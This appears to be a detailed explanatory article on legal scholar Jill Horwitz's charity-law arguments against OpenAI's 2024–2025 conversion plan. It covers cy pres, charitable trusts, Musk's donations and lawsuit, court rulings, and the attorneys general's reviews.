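# Jill Horwitz on Musk v. OpenAI and Charitable-Trust Claims

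## Jill Horwitz, charity law and the origins of the lawsuit

Jill Horwitz is an American legal scholar who studies nonprofit organizations. In 2025 she argued in print that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could not simply drop its charitable purpose, the public aim stated in a nonprofit's founding documents, to which the law commits its assets. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars, was by then suing it in a federal court in California over the same move toward profit. His case also raised the question of whether a donor has standing, the right to bring a particular claim before a court, to hold a charity to its promises. Horwitz's argument did not depend on the answer. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the case, which went to trial in 2026.

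### Horwitz's work on nonprofits

Horwitz was a professor at UCLA School of Law when she wrote about OpenAI's restructuring, and held the David Sanders chair in law and medicine there from 2020 to 2025. She is now Trobman Innovation Professor of Law at Northwestern Pritzker School of Law, with a second appointment in emergency medicine, according to her faculty page there, *Jill Horwitz*. She is emerita at UCLA, and UCLA School of Law's *Jill R. Horwitz* lists her as founding faculty director of its Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits. Rose Chan Loui, her co-author on OpenAI, is the center's founding executive director.

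The medical titles reflect her research. Horwitz has a law degree and a doctorate in health policy from Harvard, and much of her work compares nonprofit hospitals with for-profit and government ones. She was writing about charities that turn into businesses long before OpenAI existed. In 1998 she published a working paper on how states oversee hospital conversions, and another, with the economist David Cutler, on why hospitals convert and what happens afterward. A 2005 article with Marion Fremont-Smith covered the conversion of health insurers and the charitable funds involved.

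Horwitz's main contribution to charity law is the Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations, for which she was the reporter, or lead drafter. It is the first restatement on charities from the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The ALI publishes restatements to set out what the law is in a field, drawing mostly on state court decisions. Courts don't have to follow them, but often do. According to UCLA School of Law's *'Heroic' journey* (2023), the project took more than a decade, with Nancy McLaughlin of the University of Utah as associate reporter and Fremont-Smith as co-reporter in the early years. Horwitz wrote that the field badly needed such a book because few lawyers, including the judges who have to apply this law, have expertise in it.

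The volume covers the choice of legal form, changes of purpose and the standing of private parties, all of which came up in the dispute over OpenAI. A restatement describes the law in general and goes through years of comments from the ALI's members, so the volume is not Horwitz's opinion on Musk's suit. Gonzalez Rogers relied on a different book, the ALI's Restatement of Trusts, when she decided that Musk could sue.

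### How the law holds a charity to its purpose

Horwitz and Chan Loui wrote in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025) that founders who establish a nonprofit "make a public promise that the entity will advance its stated legal purposes." They explained that a board cannot later redirect the assets by its own vote alone. The state attorney general takes part, and a state court typically has to approve the change under cy pres, a doctrine that allows only a new purpose as near as possible to the old one.

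Closing the charity does not free its money for private use either. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explained in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) that federal tax law requires a Delaware charity to state in its certificate of incorporation that whatever remains after its debts are paid will go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government for public purposes.

A charity can take more than one legal form, and the difference matters a good deal in Musk's case. In a charitable trust, a person called the settlor gives property for a stated charitable purpose, and whoever holds the property has duties, enforceable in court, to use it for that purpose. A nonprofit corporation is a company without owners. Its charter states its purposes, and its directors owe their duties to the corporation in light of those purposes. OpenAI, Inc. was set up as a nonprofit corporation, not as a trust.

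The two can overlap, however, because a donor may give money to a nonprofit corporation on terms that create a trust over that gift. California courts look for a settlor who showed an intention to create a trust, trust property, and a charitable purpose. Under the Restatement of Trusts, the distinction depends on how specific the gift is. A gift to a hospital for its general purposes creates no trust, while a gift to the same hospital to support medical research does. Musk argued that his donations were specific enough to create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers referred to him as the settlor in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, issued in January 2026.

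The state attorney general enforces a charity's legal duties on the public's behalf, because there is usually no individual with an obvious claim. Shareholders can sue a business that cheats them, but a charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to benefit are the public at large, or in OpenAI's case all of humanity. Courts have also worried that charities would spend their money on lawyers if anyone could sue them. The relevant attorneys general for OpenAI were Delaware's, because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and California's, because its headquarters and most of its activities are there.

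In a remark that appears in the Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits' *Changing OpenAI's nonprofit structure could have big consequences*, Horwitz said that when the two sides of a venture between a nonprofit and a for-profit conflict, the charitable purpose must always win out. She said it is "the job of the board first, and then the regulators and the court" to see that the promise to the public is kept, and she did not mention donors.

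Most lawyers would have given a donor's lawsuit poor odds. *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Brian Quinn, a professor of corporate law at Boston College, as saying, "All those cases fail." Quinn expected a judge to throw out Musk's suit at the first opportunity, but he was wrong. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax law specialist at Cardozo Law School, agreed that American law does not favor donors, but thought the case had some merit and that a suit by the state would be much more likely to succeed.

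If enforcement is left to the state, the state may not act. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned in 2024 that "depleted budgets" would make it hard for regulators to weigh in effectively on OpenAI. In 1964, the same practical worry had led California's Supreme Court to let some private parties with a special interest in a charity sue alongside the attorney general. A special interest is a stake in the charity distinct from the general public's.

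### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2024

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs of the board. Its certificate of incorporation gave its specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology was to benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", that is, release it for anyone to use and modify. The certificate also stated that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person." This ban on private gain is unconditional, while the open-source commitment is qualified by "seek to" and "when applicable". The wording later changed, and by February 2025 the certificate that Horwitz and Chan Loui quoted gave the purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly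 AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

By 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take far more capital than donations could supply. They argued over what to do, and Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a fixed cap, and the rest would go to the nonprofit. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) stressed that the new entity had to pursue the nonprofit's mission and answered to the nonprofit's board. But an OpenAI representative testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive no residual profits until investors had received that much.

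After creating the subsidiary, OpenAI moved all of its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. The nonprofit kept legal control of the enterprise but little of what it had built. It exercised that control through OpenAI GP LLC, which it owned and which was the general partner, or managing partner, of OpenAI LP. OpenAI GP LLC also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority stake.

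Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and another $2 billion in March 2021, and agreed in January 2023 to invest $10 billion more. Each deal capped Microsoft's return, and the cap for the first was $20 billion. In February 2022, Altman was already discussing a restructuring with Microsoft whose stated objectives included removing the nonprofit from formal control.

Horwitz's first published work on OpenAI responded to the crisis of November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman as chief executive and then took him back. She, Chan Loui and the tax scholar Ellen Aprill published an article in *Tax Notes Federal* in January 2024 on how a charity's board controls its subsidiaries, followed by the shorter *Untold Nonprofit Story*. They thought the press had paid too little attention to the nonprofit. The agreements required investors to accept both capped returns and the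 nonprofit's purposes, and one operating agreement advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." But the arrangement depended on directors who would use their power. The three wrote that the directors who fired Altman were acting responsibly if they did so because they could no longer supervise him. They also anticipated that a reconstituted board might try to dissolve the charity or change its purposes, and said that the existing assets would have to stay devoted to charity in either case.

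### Musk's gifts

Court orders differ on how much Musk gave. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (March 4, 2025), Gonzalez Rogers referred to his "undisputed $44+ million donations." In the January 2026 order, she put the total at approximately $38 million. Neither order explains the difference, but the earlier figure probably followed Musk's own allegation, while the later one rested on evidence the parties had since exchanged. TweakTown's *Elon Musk files lawsuit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman for tricking him* reports that his federal suit claimed $44.6 million between 2016 and 2020, and the January 2026 order cites exhibits and a deposition. Courthouse News reports that the lower figure also came up at trial. It mentions Teslas that Musk gave to several OpenAI employees but doesn't link them to the difference.

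Of the $38 million, $12.7 million paid the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Most of the rest came in quarterly installments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017. Musk cannot have paid these in all eight quarters, which would have come to $40 million; about five installments fit the total. He paid just under $10 million of the rent after he left the board, and made his last payment on September 14, 2020.

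Both figures are far below the amounts stated publicly. At its launch in 2015, OpenAI said that Musk had committed to give as much as $1 billion over time, and in 2023 Musk wrote on X that he had donated $100 million. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes how OpenAI's lawyer confronted him at trial with the unmet pledge.

Musk gave to OpenAI through intermediaries, which later became the basis of a legal argument. OpenAI did not yet have tax-exempt status when he began giving, so at its request he first gave to YC.org, its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that accepts donations for a project and passes them on. Once OpenAI had its exemption, Musk switched to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes the tax deduction at once and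 recommends where the money should go, but the sponsoring charity owns it and has no legal duty to follow the recommendation. Musk's agreements stated that he would no longer control the assets. The intermediaries seem to have done what he asked, and neither side identified an instance where one failed to pass his money on to OpenAI.

There was also no gift agreement. According to the March 2025 order, no contract or other document apart from emails set out terms for the donations. Universities and hospitals routinely sign gift agreements with large donors, and a short one in 2016 might have settled whether a trust existed. Without one, Musk had to rely on correspondence and OpenAI's founding documents to argue that it did.

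### From the state suit to 26 claims

Musk first sued in February 2024, in a California state court. He accused OpenAI of breaking a "Founding Agreement" to remain a nonprofit. He never produced a signed agreement, and argued instead that the certificate of incorporation reflected its terms. His lawyers withdrew the case in June without giving a reason, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

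He filed again on August 5, 2024, this time in federal court, and shifted the emphasis from contract to deception. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) lists promissory fraud (making a promise one does not intend to keep) first, and federal racketeering also comes before breach of contract. *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024), filed on November 14, expanded the case to 26 claims, many of them under antitrust law, with breach of charitable trust listed 20th. The amended complaint also added Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, and xAI, Musk's own AI company, as plaintiffs and Microsoft as a defendant.

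Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was also a defendant. The complaint included a claim that OpenAI's directors had dealt with the charity for their own benefit, and California law does not let private parties bring such a claim without the attorney general. Musk's lawyers had asked Bonta to join as a plaintiff, but he had not agreed, so they named him as a defendant to bring him into the case. Musk and Zilis also asked him for relator status, which is permission to sue in the attorney general's place, and had received no answer by March 2025.

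In his charitable-trust claim, Musk alleged that he gave his money for a specific charitable purpose and on two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. He said Altman, Brockman and OpenAI accepted the money knowing this, then broke the trust by turning the organization into a closed, for-profit business. According to the complaint, the for-profit affiliates drew their value from intellectual property, staff and relationships taken out of the charity.

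OpenAI disputed Musk's account, saying that he had favored a for-profit himself, citing his emails from 2017, and had left when the others would not let him control it. It denied that there was a "conversion", because the nonprofit would continue to exist. It also cited an exchange from January 2016, a month after the founding, in which Sutskever proposed that OpenAI share less as it got closer to building AGI and Musk agreed. The exchange is fairly strong evidence against an unconditional open-source term, especially given the hedged wording of the certificate, but it is not evidence against the other term Musk claimed, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit.

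## Horwitz's case against OpenAI's first conversion plan, December 2024 to February 2025

OpenAI (2024) announced its conversion plan in a blog post on December 27, 2024. The for-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The PBC would issue ordinary shares, adopt OpenAI's mission as its public benefit, and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the subsidiary for shares in the PBC, at a value that independent financial advisers would determine. The nonprofit would then hire staff and pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science."

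OpenAI proposed the conversion to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By late 2024 it expected to need far more, and it said investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* pointed out that the post did not say the nonprofit would hand over control. Horwitz and Chan Loui believed that was the plan, and they were almost certainly right, because the post put the PBC in charge of the business and gave the nonprofit other work. OpenAI later had to revise the plan to keep the nonprofit in control.

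Their article appeared in Bloomberg Law on February 13, 2025. They objected that the plan would strip the nonprofit of its powers and release the business from its duty to advance the nonprofit's purposes. In their view, the law allows a charity to abandon its purposes only in extraordinary circumstances, and OpenAI's circumstances were not extraordinary.

### The tests for changing a charity's purpose

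English courts developed cy pres for gifts whose terms no longer made sense. *Beyond Donor Intent* explains that the name is short for *cy pres comme possible*, "as near as possible". Horwitz and Chan Loui described a two-step test. A court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court then decides whether the proposed new purpose is close enough to the old one. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law for the states, lists the same four grounds, and West Virginia Code's *Cy pres* is one enacted version. The order of the steps matters a lot for OpenAI because a charity whose purpose is still workable cannot replace it with another, however worthy.

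Three of the four grounds are easy to rule out. Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is not illegal, and Horwitz and Chan Loui did not think it impossible. "Wasteful" has a narrow legal meaning: a charity has more assets than its purpose requires. OpenAI was arguing that it had too little capital.

That leaves impracticability, which they called "ill-defined and rarely applied." Other scholars agree that it is ill-defined. Tait (2018) cites a 1973 American Bar Association report that found courts differed significantly over how impracticable a purpose had to be, and adds that little had changed thirty years later. An ill-defined test gives a charity some room to argue, but the state may oppose its request. In *In re Estate of du Pont* (Allen, 1994), Delaware's attorney general opposed a Delaware medical center's request to spend a trust fund in ways the donor had not provided for. The center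 argued that the original uses were no longer practicable.

OpenAI would have argued impracticability on the grounds that investors disliked nonprofit control. Horwitz and Chan Loui thought this argument was unlikely to persuade a court, because OpenAI's purpose was "to protect humanity, not to win the race to achieving AGI." A shortage of capital might stop OpenAI from building AGI first, but the nonprofit could still work to make AGI beneficial, whoever built it.

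The argument depends most on this step, and OpenAI's own documents support both sides. Its Charter, a policy statement separate from the legal certificate, commits OpenAI to "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome," which favors Horwitz and Chan Loui. But the Charter also states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI turns out. If that is true, falling behind would also defeat the purpose. A court would have had to decide whether it was true, with the burden of proof on OpenAI.

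Even if OpenAI had passed the first test, its new purpose would have had to be close to the old one. Horwitz and Chan Loui doubted that grants for health care, education and science would qualify. They wrote that such grants can do a lot of good but have little to do with the specific goal of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone.

OpenAI could have replied that it was not changing its purpose. The PBC would have the same mission, and the certificate already allowed the nonprofit to support "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives." That language might cover grants to put AI tutors in schools, but it would not cover general grants to hospitals, and the December post did not tie the nonprofit's future work to AI. The mission also would not have bound the PBC as it bound the nonprofit, since a PBC's directors only have to balance it against other interests.

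Horwitz and Chan Loui's article, a short piece for a general legal audience, also does not address the fact that cy pres comes from trust law while OpenAI, Inc. is a corporation. Delaware's statute, the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), covers trusts. Nonprofit corporations typically fall under a "similar but slightly different" set of rules, according to the New York Community Trust (2024). Horwitz and Chan Loui had been more careful in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, written with Aprill. There they wrote that whether existing assets must stay with OpenAI's particular purposes, and not just with charity in general, depends on the state and on the restrictions attached to the assets. But they added that Delaware case law treats a charity's general assets as devoted to that charity's purposes. So the difference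 between a trust and a corporation probably affects the procedure more than the result.

### What the nonprofit would need if it gave up control

Horwitz and Chan Loui allowed that the nonprofit could pursue approximately its current purposes without remaining the parent company, but they set three conditions.

Horwitz argued first that the nonprofit should receive fair market value for its assets, including compensation for losing control of the operating company and a share of the enormous value that OpenAI expected to create. The nonprofit should also insist on enough liquid resources to operate, presumably because it couldn't pay salaries with shares in a private company.

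Buyers normally pay a premium for control of a company, usually 20 to 30 percent and sometimes as much as 70 percent, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*. At the $300 billion valuation under discussion in early 2025, the usual premium would be $60 billion to $90 billion. In October 2024, when OpenAI's valuation was about half that, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that control was worth at least $30 billion. Horwitz and Chan Loui gave no figure. Health care, which Horwitz had studied for decades, had a precedent for a large payment. Blue Cross of California gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock after it moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s.

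Second, the nonprofit needed an independent board, which they defined as one where more than half the members have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. A director with a large Microsoft holding, for example, would presumably not count as independent.

The last condition was that the nonprofit should monitor, evaluate and report on AI companies, including the new OpenAI. This follows from the second cy pres test, because a watchdog for the AI industry is much closer to the original purpose than a funder of health care. But it is in tension with the first condition, because a nonprofit whose wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares would lose money if it published a damaging report on OpenAI. Independent directors would reduce that problem, since they would have nothing to lose personally, but the endowment could still lose value.

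Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, took a stricter view than Horwitz and Chan Loui. It argued that no amount of money would serve the charitable purpose better than control of a leading AI company. Horwitz and Chan Loui saw control as a means to that purpose, and thought the nonprofit could give up control at the right price if it kept pursuing the same purpose.

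### The 2015 and 2020 purpose clauses

Horwitz and Chan Loui quoted a later version of OpenAI's purpose clause, about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The original 2015 certificate, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's charity registry, is about funding AI research and does not mention AGI.

OpenAI amended the certificate on April 23, 2020, about a year after it created the for-profit subsidiary. The amendment added a reference to AGI and removed the commitment to open source. The corporation now promised only to "seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit, and it kept the earlier qualifier "when applicable." This was a real loosening, because a company can distribute a product by selling access to it.

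The public mission had changed earlier. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that it had "rephrased" its mission in 2019 and that the new words served the same goal. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI went further, alleging that it had pursued "one mission" since its founding and giving that mission in roughly the 2020 wording. This may fairly describe the founders' general aim, but it wrongly describes the 2015 certificate. Fortune (2026) compared, year by year, the mission statements on OpenAI's tax returns, which are a separate text.

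Horwitz's work includes both versions of the purpose clause. The March 2024 post with Aprill and Chan Loui quotes the 2015 wording as the current purpose, although it had been amended nearly four years earlier. The Bloomberg Law article uses the later text, which Delaware's attorney general had reproduced in a court brief six weeks before.

The argument would mostly still hold under the 2015 clause. Funding AI research is not unlawful, impossible or wasteful, and it is hard to call it impracticable when a charity can do it with whatever money it has. Health care grants would fit the 2015 purpose no better than the later one, and a business that keeps its models closed would fit it worse. But the line about protecting humanity and not winning a race would have less support, because the 2015 clause is about technology and who gets it. The nonprofit would also find it easier to give up control,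 because a foundation that owned no company and paid for open AI research would fit the 2015 wording very well.

Horwitz and Chan Loui did not ask whether the 2020 amendment was lawful, but a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations challenged it in April 2025. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which the coalition sent to California's attorney general, calls the removal of the open-source commitment an illegal diversion of charitable assets. The coalition argued that money given before the amendment, and anything OpenAI developed with it, had to stay with the original purpose. The 2015 certificate gives this argument some support, since it makes the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes stated there. If the coalition was right, the original purpose would govern nearly all of Musk's gifts, which ended five months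 after the amendment.

### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

A few days before the article came out, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Altman replied that OpenAI was not for sale. Horwitz commented on the bid in *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty* (Goldman, 2025), and her comments did not fully suit either man.

Horwitz said the nonprofit itself cannot be sold to Musk because only another nonprofit can own one. ("Own" here presumably means control, for instance as the nonprofit's sole member.) But its assets can be sold, and many nonprofit hospitals have sold theirs to for-profit chains. She said Altman had no authority to decide on a sale or choose the buyer, which was "up to the board of the nonprofit". State attorneys general and courts would also be involved in a transaction this large.

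These are the same rules Horwitz and Chan Loui applied to OpenAI's own plan. In both cases a for-profit buyer wanted what the charity held, and the proceeds would have stayed committed to charity whether the buyer was Musk or Altman's PBC. Horwitz did not say whether $97.4 billion was a fair price. Only Chan Loui said the bid "sets a floor" for what OpenAI had to pay the nonprofit, reasoning that the board would now have to explain any lower figure.

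The board rejected Musk's offer within days. Fortune (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, thought the board was on "perfectly solid footing" in refusing, but that the board could not ignore what the offer implied about value.

### OpenAI's answer in May 2025

OpenAI never replied directly to Horwitz's article. The closest it came was a letter its lawyers sent to California's attorney general on May 15, 2025, in response to the coalition's petition. The coalition had asked him to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets, and move them to independent nonprofits. The petition was not Horwitz's, but its footnotes cited her two 2024 papers with Aprill and Chan Loui.

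In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI mainly argued that the plan had changed. Ten days earlier, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it had announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a change of mission or a sale. OpenAI's lawyers therefore described the restructuring as "not a sale or a conversion". Withdrawing the December plan removed much of what Horwitz and Chan Loui had objected to, but it did not show that the plan was lawful.

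The new plan also raised the separate question of whether OpenAI's purpose would still come first. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that Delaware law lets a PBC's board choose profit over purpose, even when a nonprofit picked the directors. They wanted the PBC's charter to give the mission priority. Dorff also works at UCLA, but he was not speaking for Horwitz. The attorneys general addressed this concern about priority in their agreements with OpenAI that October.

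The letter also contains better evidence of impracticability than the December post. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, and that the money OpenAI did raise was conditional on changing it soon. They cited competitors' spending, including $75 billion at Google, and warned that AGI might end up with companies that have no charitable mission. This partly answers the claim that OpenAI's purpose does not require winning a race.

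But the letter undermines the case for giving up control. The investors' complaint, as the lawyers described it, was that OpenAI could not offer them traditional, easy-to-understand equity. A PBC can issue ordinary shares while a nonprofit controls it, and OpenAI now told the attorney general that this arrangement would attract the capital it needed. If so, nonprofit control had never made the purpose impracticable, and Horwitz and Chan Loui were right to doubt that a court would accept the argument that it had.

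The lawyers maintained that the nonprofit had received a fair price for the assets it transferred in 2019, based on an independent valuation. They called Musk's bid a sham and said it was irrelevant because control would not change hands. The point about control is a fair answer to the demand for a control premium, but it does not address the rest of the first condition. The nonprofit would still trade its existing economic interests, including its claim on all profits above the investors' caps, for a stake in the PBC whose size nobody had announced.

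The letter contains little about charitable trusts, a term that California officials and Musk used differently. When the state attorney general's office wrote to OpenAI in December 2024 about "assets held in charitable trust", it relied on the certificate, which commits everything the nonprofit owns to its charitable purpose. Musk claimed that his donations had created a separate trust with its own terms. OpenAI's lawyers accepted the office's broader view for the sake of argument and replied that no assets had been diverted. They left Musk's claim to the court hearing it.

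Horwitz's argument rests only on the certificate. It would apply equally if Musk had given money without conditions or given nothing, because she and Chan Loui relied on the promise the founders made to the public when they set up the corporation. For the same reason, it was of limited use to Musk. It gave the attorneys general and the courts grounds to stop the December plan, but it did not give a donor standing to ask for that.

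## The injunction ruling, the outside filings and the revised restructuring, March to October 2025

Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would halt the restructuring until the case reached trial. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that he is likely to win, that he is likely to suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair, that fairness between the parties favors him, and that an injunction would serve the public. On March 4, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers denied all four requests that Musk's side had made.

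She denied the request to stop an alleged investor boycott of OpenAI's competitors because the evidence consisted mainly of news articles. She denied the request to bar OpenAI from sharing directors with Microsoft because the two people involved had left their OpenAI seats months before the plaintiffs raised the claim. The self-dealing request failed because neither Musk nor Zilis was entitled to bring that claim.

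### The emails and the "toss-up"

The remaining request, to stop OpenAI, Inc. from converting to a for-profit or transferring major assets, depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or a contract. Musk had no gift agreement to show, so he submitted emails, along with his posts on X from 2023 and 2024 complaining of betrayal. The posts came years after his last donation, so they could prove little about its terms.

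The earliest email exchange dates from June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch. Altman described plans that included a nonprofit "for the good of the world," and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In March 2016 Brockman wrote to Musk about the organization's altruistic aims, and Musk answered, "Sounds good." The next month Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI. Two other messages, one congratulating the founders and one about hiring people to compete with Google's DeepMind, show Musk's motives but contain no terms.

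Musk came closest to stating a condition in September 2017, when the founders were arguing about a for-profit. He told them to do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" This exchange is the best evidence in the set, but a condition first stated in September 2017 could hardly apply to money Musk had already given, and he had probably paid most of his quarterly installments by then. Much of what he gave afterward was rent. None of the passages that Gonzalez Rogers quoted mentions open source, the other term Musk claimed.

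The judge called the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's position that there was no evidence it had solicited donations on these terms. But she also pointed to evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. California courts prefer to treat a gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift, which the donor can take back if the condition fails. That preference did not settle whether a handful of emails was enough to create a trust. She found the likelihood of success "a toss-up," which was too low for an injunction.

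The federal appeals court for the region also allows an injunction when the plaintiff raises only "serious questions" about the merits, if the hardships tip sharply in his favor. Gonzalez Rogers treated everything else as dependent on whether a trust existed, even though a toss-up might seem to meet this standard. Without a trust, there would be no breach to prevent and so no harm to weigh.

If there was a trust, she thought the other injunction factors favored Musk. She wrote that preventing a breach would serve the public, and quoted the 2015 certificate's ban on private gain and its open-source clause without mentioning the 2020 amendment. Fairness would also favor an injunction, because Altman and Brockman had disclaimed any intent to enrich themselves through OpenAI. She agreed with Musk's lawyers that "significant and irreparable harm" results when public money, through donors' tax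 deductions, helps fund a charity's conversion into a business.

That harm falls on taxpayers, not on Musk in particular, so it fits an attorney general's case better than a donor's. Gonzalez Rogers also wrote in a footnote that Musk's bid for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

Because of the public interest at stake, the judge offered to try the charitable-trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, in the fall of 2025 if the rest of the case was postponed. She thought the full case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. By mid-April, a jury trial was scheduled for spring 2026.

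### What outsiders told the court

An amicus brief is a filing by someone who is not a party but wants to inform the court. The first in this case came in December 2024 from Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) supported only the part of Musk's motion that would stop the restructuring, and did not address his antitrust claims. Encode argued that the restructuring would harm society at large, and that neither Musk nor OpenAI could be relied on to represent the public's interest. Microsoft opposed the filing, according to Law360's list of court papers, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

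Gonzalez Rogers also accepted a late-December brief from Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, and let Musk file a response. Jennings told the court that she was reviewing the transaction herself under Delaware law, and she took no side on Musk's motion.

The federal government submitted a similar document, called a statement of interest, in January 2025. It dealt with the antitrust claims, not charity law. The Federal Trade Commission's *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* described it as "supporting Elon Musk." The March order cites none of these three filings, so there is no sign that they changed the result.

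Twelve former OpenAI employees next sought to file a brief, on April 11, 2025, through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) describes the brief as backing Musk's effort to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The former employees recounted meetings and memos in which, they said, OpenAI's leaders had made promises to staff about the mission. Fortune (2025) quoted a passage about the charter and mission serving as "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public." OpenAI answered that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, had also chosen to be a PBC.

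Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the employees' amicus brief when she ruled on motions to dismiss that spring. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues before her. She did not find that the employees were wrong. Accounts of who promised what belong in testimony, where the other side can cross-examine, rather than in a brief like this.

In the lawsuit, OpenAI later subpoenaed some of the groups that had opposed its restructuring. TIME reported that at least seven advocacy groups, including Encode and the San Francisco Foundation, received subpoenas between August and October 2025. OpenAI said it was looking for ties to Musk. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thought the subpoenas looked like an attempt to intimidate critics.

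### Appeals to the attorneys general

The open letter from Not for Private Gain, dated April 17, 2025, was addressed to Jennings and Bonta, who could enforce OpenAI's certificate without proving that anyone's emails had created a trust. The letter is separate from these briefs, and its signatories never filed it in Musk's case. The signatories, who included Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, asked the two offices to demand answers from OpenAI and to make sure that the nonprofit kept control.

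The letter draws heavily on Altman's testimony. In May 2023 he told Congress that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission, and he listed the safeguards: nonprofit control, a legal duty to put the mission first, a majority of independent directors, capped profits, and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. The signatories asked why these had become obstacles by 2024. They also warned that a PBC's shareholders, unlike the public, can sue its directors over the balance between profit and public benefit, so moving control to a PBC would shift enforcement from the attorneys general to people with a financial reason to want more profit.

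Three days earlier, Bonta's office had declined to join Musk's suit. Tong reported on the office's letter on April 15 in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The office wrote that Musk had not adequately shown that the public would benefit if the state joined, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was.

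The refusal was about Musk and left open whether OpenAI's plan was lawful. Bonta's office was still investigating that plan and probably had little to gain from tying its investigation to a lawsuit by the owner of a competing AI company.

### Why OpenAI kept nonprofit control

When OpenAI dropped its first plan on May 5, 2025, it credited discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) similarly attributes the new plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both offices had begun their inquiries well before the March ruling. Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year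 and a half, so its investigation began around spring 2024, before Musk filed his federal suit.

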